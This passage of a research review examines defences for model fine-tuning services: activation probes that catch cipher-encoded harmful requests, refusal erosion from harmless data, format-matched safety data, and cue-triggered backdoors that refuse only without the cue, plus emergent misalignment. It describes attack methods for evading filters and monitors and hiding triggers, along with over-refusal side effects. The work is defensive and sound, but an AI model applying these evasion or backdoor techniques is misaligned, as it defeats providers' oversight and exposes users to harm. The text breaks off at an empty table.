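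Four of the seven ciphers were available for building the monitor, and the researchers held back the other three for testing. Two of those three came from families already seen in training, and the third belonged to a family of its own. Testing on unseen ciphers matters because a real provider will not know the attacker's cipher in advance, so accuracy on familiar ciphers is weak evidence of how well the monitor would work in practice. No cipher-request pair appeared in both training and testing.

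### What the monitors look at

The main monitor is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. When the model has processed the last piece of a request, its 32nd layer holds a long list of numbers, h. The probe computes

score = σ(w · h + c)

where w and c are learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A score above a chosen threshold marks the request as harmful. Most of the middle layers worked about as well as the 32nd.

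The reasoning is that a model can't give a useful answer to an encoded request without representing what the request is about. A text filter has access only to the encoded text, but the model's internal activity should reflect the meaning. Halawi and colleagues had suggested the idea but couldn't try it because OpenAI does not release its models' weights. They showed that the fine-tuned GPT-4 flagged 99.2% of its own encoded harmful outputs when asked to judge them, while the original GPT-4 flagged 4.2%, so the compromised model had the knowledge needed to spot the harm. A hostile customer could also train that model to give false verdicts, but would have no access to a probe's weights.

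Youstra and colleagues trained a single probe on activity from many fine-tuned copies, and they consider this the key to its performance on new ciphers. They compared it with three other monitors: OpenAI's moderation tool, a Claude Sonnet model without the customer's fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model judging its own inputs. They instructed the last two to watch for encoded messages and gave them examples.

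### Accuracy on unseen ciphers

| Monitor | New cipher, known family, scrambled text | New cipher, known family, ordinary-looking text | New family |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Separate Claude model | 100% | 80.7% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned model judging itself | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| Probe | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

The paper's headline figure is "over 99%", but the probe fell short of that on one of the three ordinary-looking ciphers. On the other two ciphers, the probe did slightly worse than the language models, which is unsurprising because scrambled text looks suspicious to anyone told to look for it. The probe does better than the language models on text that looks innocent. On one such cipher, which was in the probe's training data, the separate Claude model caught only 45.8%. An attacker would choose a cipher that looks innocent, so comparing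 worst cases is fairer than comparing averages, and the probe does much better in the worst case.

A probe trained only on plain text was poor at detecting harm in unseen ciphers. Adding one cipher family to its training data improved it sharply, and each further family helped a little more.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the researchers left harmless use of a cipher-trained model undefined, so the benchmark includes the cipher-trained copies only with harmful requests. A probe could score well by detecting the cipher rather than the harm. The same doubt applies to the finding that about 100 independent directions in the model's activity each separate harmful from harmless inputs, because cipher and ordinary text presumably differ in many ways. This may not matter much for catching attackers, but an honest customer with a private code or an unusual data format might constantly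 set off false alarms.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence that probes respond to meaning. It tests existing probes on enciphered text without retraining them, and measures their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give 50%. The AUROC was about 60% when the model could not read the ciphers, and rose to as much as 98.85% after fine-tuning taught the model to read them. The ciphers were the same before and after, so the look of the text can't explain the rise.

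This seems to conflict with Youstra's probe performing poorly when trained only on plain text. Both results may hold because AUROC measures only ranking, so a probe could rank encoded requests correctly even if the threshold set on plain text is wrong for them. This is a guess, since the two groups also used different kinds of probe and different ciphers.

### Costs and blind spots

Running a probe takes little computing power because it uses values the model has already computed. According to *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), probes use roughly a millionth of the computing power of a separate language-model monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes often catch problems earlier and more efficiently than text classifiers. Building a probe takes more work because the provider has to fine-tune copies of its own model on several ciphers and collect their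 activations. It would probably have to repeat this for each new base model, since a probe's weights fit one model's internal layout.

False alarms are the larger ongoing problem. The probe's accuracy on the harmless fine-tuned copies was never below 99.6%. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are encoded and harmful. If 0.4% of the harmless requests trigger the alarm, the provider gets about 4,000 false alarms and at most 100 real ones. At most about one alarm in forty is real, so blocking every flagged request would be unreasonable. Youstra and colleagues suggest sending requests with middling scores for further review, and a compute-intensive language-model check is practical when it applies to 4,000 requests instead of a million.

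Youstra and colleagues did not test their probe against an attacker who knows about it. This is a serious gap because the attacker supplies training data for the model whose activity the probe reads. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) cites work in which models learned to evade certain monitors of this type through reinforcement learning fine-tuning. A customer who can only upload examples and never sees the probe's scores is in a weaker position than those experimenters, but how much weaker is unknown. Youstra and colleagues also did not test the probe on attacks that carry information through harmless choices of wording.

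A probe also leaves the model itself compromised, because it only stops harmful use after the provider has hosted the model. Some newer methods inspect the training file instead. In 2024, GPT-4 could not work out Halawi's ciphers from 25 examples, but Egler and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 could learn such ciphers from a customer's file well enough to question the fine-tuned model in cipher. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* recovered harmful instructions from enciphered training data with SALVE, a method that approximates the effect of fine-tuning on that data. Screening that fails today may therefore work against the same ciphers in a year or two, although attackers' models improve as well.

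### Encoded refusals in the safety data

A provider could try to close the gap by encoding some of the refusals it injects. No experiment described above tests this, so the case for it rests on analogies.

The probe results are the best argument that refusals could transfer across encodings. If training a probe on one cipher family helps it on others, the model's representation of harm may be partly independent of the encoding, and refusals might attach to that representation. Research on languages is more mixed. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), safety training only in widely used languages left Qwen3 8B with a harmful-response rate of 23.39% on one multilingual test, and adding examples in other languages helped. This suggests safety training needs at least some examples outside its original format for refusals to transfer.

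*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) offers evidence about how far such examples might generalize. It identified patterns of internal activity that accompany refusal in different languages, then removed them to see whether the model stopped refusing. Removing the English pattern worked in every language tested. Removing the patterns from Bashkir and Tajik, in which the model had little safety training, had no measurable effect in any language, including their own. The model seems to have a shared mechanism for refusing, but a language that safety training barely covered may not be connected to it. A cipher newly invented by the customer is probably even less connected than Tajik.

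Halawi and colleagues count about 4 × 10²⁶ ciphers in a single simple family, so a provider can't include safety data for each one and would have to rely on the model generalising from a few. Earlier results from targeted training are not encouraging. Wei and colleagues found that Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request wrapped in role play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but was still vulnerable to other attacks. It also refused a harmless request in the same format.

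When the base model can't read a cipher, training it on encoded refusals doesn't teach it which requests are harmful. The easiest thing for it to learn is to refuse any input that looks unusual, which would hurt customers who work with protein sequences, machine logs or rare languages. To teach the model to refuse based on meaning, the provider would first have to teach it to read the cipher, and would then be giving every customer a model that can read it.

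Encoded refusals also lack the probe's main protection, because they train the same weights as the customer's examples. In Halawi's comparison, the refusals were responses to encoded requests, yet the model still complied with 99.4% of encoded harmful requests in the attack's own setting. It had learned to tell the two settings apart, and adding more encodings would not obviously prevent this kind of conditional behaviour.

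Writing the refusals in the customer's own encoding would spare the provider from covering many possible encodings, but a provider that can identify the encoding can also decode the file, and rejecting a harmful job is simpler than counteracting it. Encoded refusals look most worthwhile for the few common encodings that the base model can already read, because the model can understand a harmful request in them and may answer it, as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 sometimes did in tests by Wei and colleagues. For ciphers that a customer introduces, the evidence for monitoring the model's activity is much stronger than the evidence for encoded refusals.

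## Harmless-looking data that weakens refusals

Ciphers hide harmful content from data screening, but a customer can also weaken refusals, even by accident, with examples that contain nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues imagine a customer who fine-tunes a model to tutor high-school students, assumes that the original safety training will survive, and ends up offering a tutor that answers harmful requests. A hostile customer can cause the same damage on purpose, and a content filter can't easily distinguish the two customers' training files.

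### How ordinary answers erode refusals

An ordinary training file pairs each request with a helpful answer, and nothing in it trains the model to refuse. The file contains no harmful requests, so any change in how the model answers them comes from generalisation, when a habit of complying learned on recipes and summaries carries over to requests the model used to refuse.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why harmless-looking data weakens refusals. One is forgetting, in which a network trained on new data loses earlier behaviour that the new data doesn't exercise. The other is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers balance the two during safety training, and fine-tuning on a file that contains only compliant answers shifts the model towards helpfulness. If forgetting were the only cause, how a customer phrases harmless questions should matter little, but if the tension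 contributes, data that stresses obedience should do more damage.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations from recent research. Safety training may act mostly on the first few words of an answer and on a small fraction of the weights, so small changes can undo it. Fine-tuning may also pull a model back towards what it learned from the much larger body of text used in its initial training. A third group of studies finds that the damage depends on how closely the customer's examples resemble those used in safety training.

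In the most detailed recent account, *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm largely intact but disrupts the step that turns recognition into a refusal. They fine-tuned a safe version of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 ordinary instructions and measured after each layer how strongly the model's internal state favoured words that open a refusal over words that open a compliant answer. In the safe model, the refusal signal was stronger in the last layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still rose through the network, but the compliance signal rose earlier and went higher.

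They then copied the safe model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model at the point where it chooses its first word, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence about where the damage happened than it may seem, because the final layer's state almost determines the first word, so replacing it comes close to replacing the decision itself.

Their recovery results are more persuasive. Ten safety examples, applied after the harmless training, brought the harmful-response rate back to 0% in both of the model families they tested. Fifty safety examples were enough after a job of 5,000 harmless ones. Making the fine-tuned model begin its reply with a stock apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. The apology doesn't indicate which requests are harmful, so the model must still have had some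 of that knowledge.

For a provider, this suggests that the timing of the refusals may matter as much as their number, because refusals applied at the end don't compete with the customer's examples the way refusals mixed into the job do. But Guo and colleagues repaired damage from ordinary data, with no attacker trying to make it last. A rate of 0% after ten examples also raises the question of how many reasonable requests the repaired model would refuse.

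### Accidental erosion

In 2023, Qi and colleagues measured how much refusals weaken by accident when a model is fine-tuned on three public datasets that developers commonly use to make models more helpful. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images.

| Model and dataset | Harmful-response rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
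| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Both fine-tuned models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests, whichever dataset was used. Qi and colleagues suspect that the original safety training covered these categories thinly, though the pretraining data could also be responsible. Training Llama with higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened its refusals further. The provider of a fine-tuning service usually controls those settings, so it can limit some of the damage without changing the data.

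They also mixed in safety data, as in their experiment with harmful examples. On Alpaca, 250 safety examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, 500 lowered it to 19.7%, and 1,000 left it at 22.1%. The 1,000 examples removed a little over a third of the increase that fine-tuning had caused. Quadrupling the safety data from 250 examples made no visible difference, so a shortage of refusals is probably not the main problem. More examples may not have helped because they came from a collection of hostile questions, which may have taught the model little about tailored financial advice or campaign material, two of the test's categories.

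Newer models are no more resistant. Guo and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on Qi's 330 requests, using a different judge. They tested each model as released and after extra safety training on 256 or 10,000 examples, which reduced its harmfulness rate to 0%. Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples raised the rate to between 59.6% and 85.7%. Even the versions trained on 10,000 extra safety examples reached 59.6% and 67.5%.

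These figures probably overstate what happens in a commercial service, because the training also damaged the models in other ways. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the released Llama model fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, which is barely better than guessing and too poor for a commercial product. With low-rank adaptation, the method Microsoft uses, the same Llama model had a rate of 2.4% after 100 examples, below its 6.2% before fine-tuning, and kept nearly all of its MMLU score. That protection wore off with more examples, and after 5,000 the rate was 44.8% for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen.

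Customers who fine-tune for a narrow task may be at less risk than those who upload general instructions. In *Do as I Do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat separately on seven public datasets in which each question has a known correct answer, including school maths, true-or-false reading questions, multiple-choice exams and sentence completion. They used the format each dataset's creators recommend, then tested the resulting models on a standard list of harmful instructions and a second list of harmful questions. The original model answered 0% of the instructions and 19% of the questions harmfully. After fine-tuning, the rate on the instructions was still 0% for every dataset, and the rate on the questions fell slightly, to between 14% and 18%.

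Eiras and colleagues conclude that benign users are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident, and contrast this with the 16.1% and 12.1% that Qi and colleagues found for Alpaca and Dolly. The results are only loosely comparable, since Qi's team used its own 330 requests and trained all the weights, while they used low-rank adaptation. Their explanation is still plausible. A model that learns to answer with a letter or a number learns little about writing the long, compliant answers that harmful requests call for.

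Later results weaken this reassurance. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), low-rank adaptation on the same school maths problems, GSM8K, substantially weakened refusals in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than training on harmful data did. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, three models fine-tuned on dialogues to summarise, with no harmful content added, had harmful-response rates between 20.5% and 24.8%. One of them was Llama 2 7B Chat, the model Eiras and colleagues used, although in this case the researchers trained all its weights. A provider therefore can't exempt a job from safety testing just because the customer describes it as a narrow task.

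### Turning harmless data into an attack

Qi and colleagues noted in 2023 that an attacker who knew that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken refusals could look for the harmless datasets that weaken them most. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) shows that fine-tuning models that accept audio input on selected harmless recordings raised their rate of compliance with harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87.1%.

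Harmless examples can weaken refusals even when they aren't selected to do so. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how strongly each would push the weights in a direction that conflicts with safety, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 least conflicting. With one published ranking method, this lowered the rate from 83.0% with random examples to 54.2% in one version of the model, and by less in the others. With a second method, it made one version less safe than random selection did. Every subset left the rate above 52%. If this holds under gentler training, a provider that screens out the riskiest harmless examples will reduce the damage but won't prevent it.

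An attacker can also write data that stresses obedience but contains nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that give the model a new identity as an agent that always does what the user says. Their GPT-4 judge had flagged every one of their openly harmful examples, but neither it nor OpenAI's moderation tool flagged any of these ten. Fine-tuning on them raised the harmfulness rate from 0% to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The original models kept refusing when the researchers assigned them the same identity through the system prompt.

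Safety data worked much better here than on Alpaca. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell to 43.3% with three safety examples added to the original ten, 40.0% with five, and 13.0% with ten. Ten refusals thus removed about 85% of the increase, though the model had started at 0%. They also made up half the file, a share that would be impractical for any provider on a job of ordinary size.

Ten strange examples are also easy for a person to notice. Eiras and colleagues asked whether a hostile customer could hide the same idea in a normal task dataset. They rewrote each of their seven datasets in three ways without changing the facts: adding an obedient identity, rewording the questions and answers as instructions and full replies, and doing both. They formatted the harmful test requests like the training data, as an attacker would.

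| Dataset | Task | Normal format | Worst recast version | Highest share of any version flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | True-or-false reading questions | 0% | 22.7% | 0.46% |
| GSM8K | School maths | 0% | 45.4% | 0.04% |
| HellaSwag | Sentence completion | 0% | 84.4% | 0.45% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams | 0% | 51.9% | 0.36% |
| OpenBookQA | Sentence completion | 0% | 34.2% | 0.26% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 0% | 79.8% | 0.61% |
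| WinoGrande | Sentence completion | 0% | 63.3% | 0.10% |

The rates are for the harmful instructions; on the harmful questions, each dataset's worst version reached between 54% and 81%. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at most 0.61% of the examples in any version, compared with 70% of ten openly harmful examples from Qi's experiment. It also flagged up to 0.14% of the normally formatted data, so a provider that caught these files by their content would have to reject some honest customers.

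The difference between the two middle columns supports the idea that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Both use the same questions and correct answers, so forgetting caused by new subject matter can't explain the 80-point gap. The rewording changed how strongly the data rewarded following instructions. It also made the examples look more like the test requests, which may explain part of the rise.

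The attack is unreliable. One kind of recasting produced a rate of 45.4% on one dataset and 0.6% on another, and Eiras and colleagues point out that the attacker can neither steer it towards a particular harm nor guarantee that it works. It can also make the model worse at the task. On GSM8K, fine-tuning on the versions reworded as instructions lowered accuracy from 19.1% to 3.8% and 6.9%. In most other cases fine-tuning still improved task performance, so a provider that checks only for improvement would see an ordinary successful job.

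Eiras and colleagues describe their recast datasets as demonstrations, and expect that checking the data's structure rather than its content would easily catch them. That seems right for datasets that repeat an identity in every example. The reworded versions are harder to catch, because many honest customers also write instructions and full replies.

### Matching the refusals to the customer's format

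*Do as I Do (Safely)* proposes that the provider match the format of its safety data to the customer's data. Before training, the provider gives a second language model a few of the customer's examples, along with a harmful request and refusal from its own safety data. The second model rewrites the request and refusal in the style and layout of the customer's examples while keeping their meaning. If the customer's file consists of multiple-choice questions, the second model writes the harmful requests as multiple-choice questions too, each answered with a refusal.

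The researchers tested this on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, acting as both the customer and the provider. They used PIQA, whose questions each offer two ways of doing an everyday task, and a mixing rate of 10%. The table gives the harmful-response rate, with PIQA accuracy in brackets. The original model had a harmful-response rate of 0% and an accuracy of 83.6%.

| Customer's data | No safety data | Standard safety data | Matched safety data |
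|---|---|---|---|
| Normal format | 0.2% (86.9%) | 0% (88.5%) | 0% (89.1%) |
| Obedient identity | 56.0% (83.9%) | 23.9% (85.3%) | 0% (84.7%) |
| Reworded as instructions | 29.4% (76.1%) | 0% (20.9%) | 0% (68.9%) |
| Both | 28.3% (61.8%) | 12.1% (82.0%) | 0% (80.3%) |

Harmful-response rates were as high as 23.9% with standard safety data and 0% in every test with matched data. Standard data also gave a 0% rate on the reworded instructions, but that is weak evidence of safety because the model scored only 20.9% on questions where guessing would score about 50%. Either it had stopped answering in a form that the scoring could read or it was refusing ordinary questions.

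The gap between the two kinds of safety data was even wider on Llama 2 7B Chat. Fine-tuning on the most damaging version of PIQA gave a rate of 79.8%. Making standard refusals half of the training data lowered the rate only to 77.1%, while matched refusals in the same proportion lowered it to 0.2%. With matched data, the rate on the harmful instructions never exceeded 0.2% in tests on three datasets and all four formats. For honest customers, making matched refusals half of the training data lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points.

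Even with only 1% matched data, the rate was below 5% in most cases, while standard data left it at 40% or more against the most damaging recasting at every mixing rate up to 50%. So little is needed because harmless-looking data contains no harmful requests. In the earlier formula for the probability of complying, a / (a + b), this makes a, the weight on compliant answers to such requests, zero. Once the refusals are in the customer's format, nothing in the file contradicts them, and they have to overcome only the general habit of complying. Openly harmful examples do contradict the refusals, so these results don't show that 1% would be enough against such examples.

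*When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) found a similar result without using an obedient identity or any other attack. It fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 instructions that ask for lists or for poems, and added 50 safety examples in one of several styles. On the lists, ordinary safety examples and examples stripped of any style both lowered the harmful-response rate, but only examples in the customer's own style fully preserved the model's safety. The difference was larger for poems. The safety examples made up about 0.5% of the data, few enough for a provider to add to every job.

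Matching the subject of the safety data to the customer's task also seems to help, up to a point. In *SPARD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the rate fell from 68.8% to 11.4% as the safety examples became more similar to the customer's data, then rose to 16.6% when they became too similar to cover other kinds of harm.

### When standard refusals make things worse

The most surprising result in *Do as I Do (Safely)* comes from a file of PIQA examples split evenly among the three kinds of recasting. Without safety data, Llama 2 7B Chat had a harmful-response rate of 7.5% on the harmful instructions. Adding standard safety data raised it to 27.9%. On the harmful questions, the rate was 54% with or without standard safety data. Matched safety data lowered the rates to 0% on the instructions and 4% on the questions. The researchers read the rewritten refusals and found that they covered all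 three styles about equally.

Standard safety data also raised the rate when the PIQA data had only the obedient identity, from 8.3% to 25.2%. The researchers also tried using only the 100 longest safety examples, on the theory that longer examples teach more. On Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on PIQA in its normal format, this raised the rate from 0% to 39.4%, so the safeguard badly harmed an innocent customer's model.

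The paper doesn't explain the increases. One possibility is that refusals in a distinct format give the model an easy way to tell when to refuse, so it learns to comply more freely elsewhere. Another is that results vary a lot between training runs, and each setting seems to have had only one run. The second explanation would be less worrying, but it would also make the smaller improvements in the same tables hard to trust. Either way, a provider can't assume that adding refusals does no harm, and needs to compare jobs with and without them.

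Eiras and colleagues tried a simpler defence, a system prompt telling the fine-tuned models that they could not be obedient agents. It failed, lowering the rate on the most damaging version of PIQA only from 79.8% to 72.1%.

### Costs and weaknesses of matching

Rewriting takes a second model and some computing time on every job, and Eiras and colleagues warn that a provider may have to convert its whole safety dataset for each customer. But their 1% result implies that a job of 10,000 examples would need only about a hundred rewritten refusals. Models trained with matched data refused harmless questions that sound dangerous more often than models trained with standard data, but less often than the original model.

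The more serious problem is that the customer's text now feeds into the provider's safety process. Eiras and colleagues warn that an attacker could write examples aimed at the rewriting model. The rewritten refusals might then fail to cover the harmful requests the attacker plans to send later, or the rewriting model might produce harmful answers instead of refusals. In the second case, the provider would itself add harmful examples to the fine-tuning job after data screening had finished.

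They suggest showing the rewriting model some hostile examples, having it reason step by step so that it notices and corrects unsafe answers, or fine-tuning a model for this task. They tested none of these. A provider could also check, before using each rewritten example, that the request is still harmful and the answer is still a refusal. This is much easier than screening the customer's file, because the provider knows what each example should say.

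It is harder to check whether the rewritten refusals cover everything in the file. In the mixed-style test, each style made up a third of the data, so even a small sample would usually include more than one. Some files contain rare formats, which a sample of a few examples will usually miss. Grouping the customer's examples by format and sampling from each group would help. The method also assumes that the rewriting model can read the data, which it can't do if the customer invented the cipher.

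### Harmful content inside ordinary examples

The recast datasets are entirely harmless. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* studies training examples that are mostly useful but contain a small harmful part. A filter that gives each example a single verdict is judging mostly ordinary text. In the paper's tests, Granite Guardian 3.0 8B and ShieldGemma 9B, two models built to detect harmful content, blocked far fewer of these examples than of the same harmful content on its own. They blocked fewer still as the amount of surrounding ordinary text increased.

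The researchers then compared four training methods on three open models and three combinations of task and harmful data, with hidden content in every training example. They also tested Qwen2.5 7B with hidden content in only 5% or 1% of its maths examples.

| Training method | All examples altered: lowest and highest rate | 5% altered | 1% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% to 91.5% | 51.5% | 31.8% |
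| Lisa | 22.7% to 82.4% | 39.3% | 28.7% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 20.3% to 82.7% | 36.4% | 27.2% |
| DR-SFT, the paper's own method | 1.3% to 75.4% | 29.6% | 16.3% |

Lisa is the alternating method described earlier, and constrained fine-tuning limits how far the model may move from its original answers. The version tested here applies the tightest limits to the first few words of each answer, because safety training mostly affects those words. This is reasonable when a harmful answer starts at the beginning, but hidden content can start anywhere, including where the limits are looser.

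DR-SFT decides word by word. It compares two reference models, a safe one and a copy whose safety the researchers deliberately broke by training it on 2,500 unsafe examples. If the broken model finds the next word of an answer much more likely than the safe model does, the word is probably part of something harmful. At the settings used in the paper, the speed at which the model learns from each word comes to about

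w = min(1, 2 · p_safe / (p_safe + p_broken))

where p_safe and p_broken are the probabilities that the two reference models give to that word. When they agree, w is 1 and the model learns normally. If the safe model gives a word a probability of 1% and the broken one gives it 50%, w is about 0.04, and the model learns almost nothing from it. A provider can keep the useful parts of an example without having to accept or reject the whole.

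The paper highlights rates of 1% to 3%, but only two of the nine combinations in the table's first column got that low, both on Llama 2 7B Chat with maths problems. In the other seven, the rates after DR-SFT were between 19.0% and 75.4%. DR-SFT usually did much better than the alternatives, but most of the resulting models were still too unsafe for any provider to host.

The low-share columns are harder to interpret. With 1% of the examples altered, ordinary fine-tuning gave 31.8%, but the same model reached 20.5% after training on harmless dialogue summaries, so some of the 31.8% may be accidental weakening of refusals. Fine-tuning on the maths problems with nothing hidden in them would have shown how much.

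DR-SFT adds little computing time. Breaking the reference model took about a minute on four high-end GPUs, and comparing the two models on 8,000 examples took another 52 seconds. The method's main weakness is that it detects only the kinds of harm that the broken model learned. If a customer's hidden content is of a kind missing from those 2,500 unsafe examples, the two reference models may not differ on it, and the method will treat it as ordinary text. Cutting the unsafe examples to 250 raised the rate in one test from 14.3% to 19.8%.

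The paper doesn't test plain injected safety data. The nearest evidence is Lisa, which also trains on refusals and left at least 22.7% in every combination. Format-matched refusals might do better, since the rewriting model could place a harmful request among ordinary ones and refuse only that part. But harmful answers hidden in a customer's file would contradict those refusals, so a 1% mixing rate would probably no longer be enough.

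## Models that refuse only in the format of the safety data

Injected refusals in the customer's own format work best when nothing in the customer's file contradicts them. A hostile customer can leave plain requests alone and train the model to comply with harmful ones only when a particular cue is present. The model then refuses harmful requests that resemble the safety data but still answers them for anyone who knows the cue. Security researchers call this a backdoor. The cue can be an encoded input, a phrase, a layout, a system prompt or a topic.

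### Why the loss allows two rules

The loss measures how well the model predicts each answer given the system prompt and user message before it. One model can therefore fit both the customer's data and the provider's safety data if any feature of those inputs reliably distinguishes the customer's harmful requests from the provider's, as encoding did.

Suppose the provider adds plain harmful requests with refusals, and the customer supplies harmful requests that contain a cue, each with a compliant answer. If a model follows its rule for when to refuse 99% of the time, an example that agrees with the rule has a loss of −log 0.99, or about 0.01, and one that contradicts it has a loss of −log 0.01, or about 4.61.

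| Policy | Loss on the provider's refusals | Loss on the customer's cue-marked examples | Average, equal numbers | Average, nine refusals per harmful example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse harmful requests | 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.31 | 0.47 |
| Never refuse them | 4.61 | 0.01 | 2.31 | 4.15 |
| Refuse unless the cue is present | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the model couldn't detect the cue, its best policy with equal numbers of refusal and compliance examples would be to comply half the time, at a loss of 0.69. Adding more refusals lowers the loss from always refusing, so the customer's examples push a cautious model less strongly toward complying. But refusing only when the cue is present still fits the data best at any mixing rate below 100%.

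Refusal examples also have less effect as the model learns to refuse. If the model can only comply or refuse, and q is its current probability of complying with a request, then training on a refusal lowers the log-odds of complying in proportion to q, while training on a harmful example raises them in proportion to 1 − q. A safety-trained model starts with q near zero, so at first the customer's examples have almost all the effect. The refusals start to matter only when compliance has spread to plain requests, and their effect fades once the model refuses those requests again. This is a simplification, because real answers are long and the updates interact, but it agrees with the finding of Zhang and colleagues that a model learns little from refusals it would have given anyway.

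Training doesn't always reach the best-fitting policy, because behaviour learned in one context can leak into others. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on examples that were all appropriate in their own context, then tested the models in contexts where the same behaviour is wrong. The share of misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy.

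Leakage mostly hurts the attacker. Compliance that spreads to requests without the cue can show up in a post-training audit, and refusals that spread to requests with the cue weaken the attack. Injected safety data may reduce the spread of compliance, as refusals did in Halawi and colleagues' comparison.

### A cue on GPT-3.5 Turbo

In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They added the same cue to each of 100 harmful requests, kept the harmful answers, and mixed in 100 of Bianchi and colleagues' refusals to requests without the cue. The 330 test requests were new to the model.

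| Training data | Test requests | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | Plain | 1.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | Plain | 91.8% |
| 100 harmful examples and 100 refusals | Plain | 23.0% |
| 100 cue-marked harmful examples and 100 refusals | Plain | 4.2% |
| 100 cue-marked harmful examples and 100 refusals | With the cue | 63.3% |

With the same number of refusals, marking the harmful examples made the model look much safer on plain requests but behave much worse on marked ones. The 4.2% is also within the 0% to 5.5% range that the unmodified model showed under different system prompts. A provider that tested only plain requests would have found about 14 harmful answers out of 330 and had little reason to block the model, although adding the cue would have raised that number to about 209.

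The refusals still helped in the marked context, where the rate was 63.3%, well below the 91.8% that the harmful examples produced alone. Some of the refusing probably carried over, and the refusals may also have made the cue harder to learn. The experiment used one model and one cue, so it's hard to say how much the gap would vary.

Qi and colleagues included the refusals to keep the model well behaved when the cue was absent. A service that injects its own safety data would supply such refusals for the attacker. Halawi and colleagues wrote their own refusals, but ordinary ones from a public collection were enough for Qi and colleagues.

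The cue does not hide the harmful requests and answers in the training file. They were in readable English, so data screening could have caught them. The 2023 result depends partly on how weak screening was, since OpenAI's had let through all 100 of the unmarked examples. A provider with good screening is exposed to this attack mainly when the harmful content is also encoded, hidden inside ordinary examples, or too subtle to detect.

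### Dilution does not help

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied the same kind of split in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their training data contained harmless instructions, harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful requests marked with a cue and paired with harmful answers. They varied the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and trained five models for each setting.

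The attack's success depended mainly on the number of cue-marked examples, and a hundredfold increase in harmless data made little difference. This is another reason for providers not to judge a file by the share of harmful examples in it. The fine-tuned models scored about as well on standard tests of ability as models trained without the marked examples, so providers can't detect the attack by looking for a drop in quality.

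The models also kept refusing harmful requests that had no cue or had a cue similar to the real one. The rule they learned was apparently quite specific, so an auditor who tries a similar cue may find nothing wrong.

Souly and colleagues always used as many refusals as marked examples, so r, the number of harmful examples per refusal, stayed at 1. This is an important limit for injected safety data, because they did not test whether ten refusals for every marked example would slow the learning enough to matter in a short job, even though the split policy would still fit best.

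### Conditional misalignment without an attacker

A model can learn a split like this without anyone intending it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, began to behave badly on unrelated subjects, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested three proposed remedies and found that each can leave the bad behaviour in place for prompts that resemble the bad training data.

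They asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, sampled 100 answers to each, and had GPT-4o judge which answers were misaligned. Unlike the harmful-response rate, this rate measures how often a model gives misaligned answers to harmless questions.

The first remedy the researchers tested was mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures, then asked the questions twice, once normally and once with a system prompt that requested the answer as a piece of code.

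| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, normal | GPT-4o, coding context | GPT-4.1, normal | GPT-4.1, coding context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
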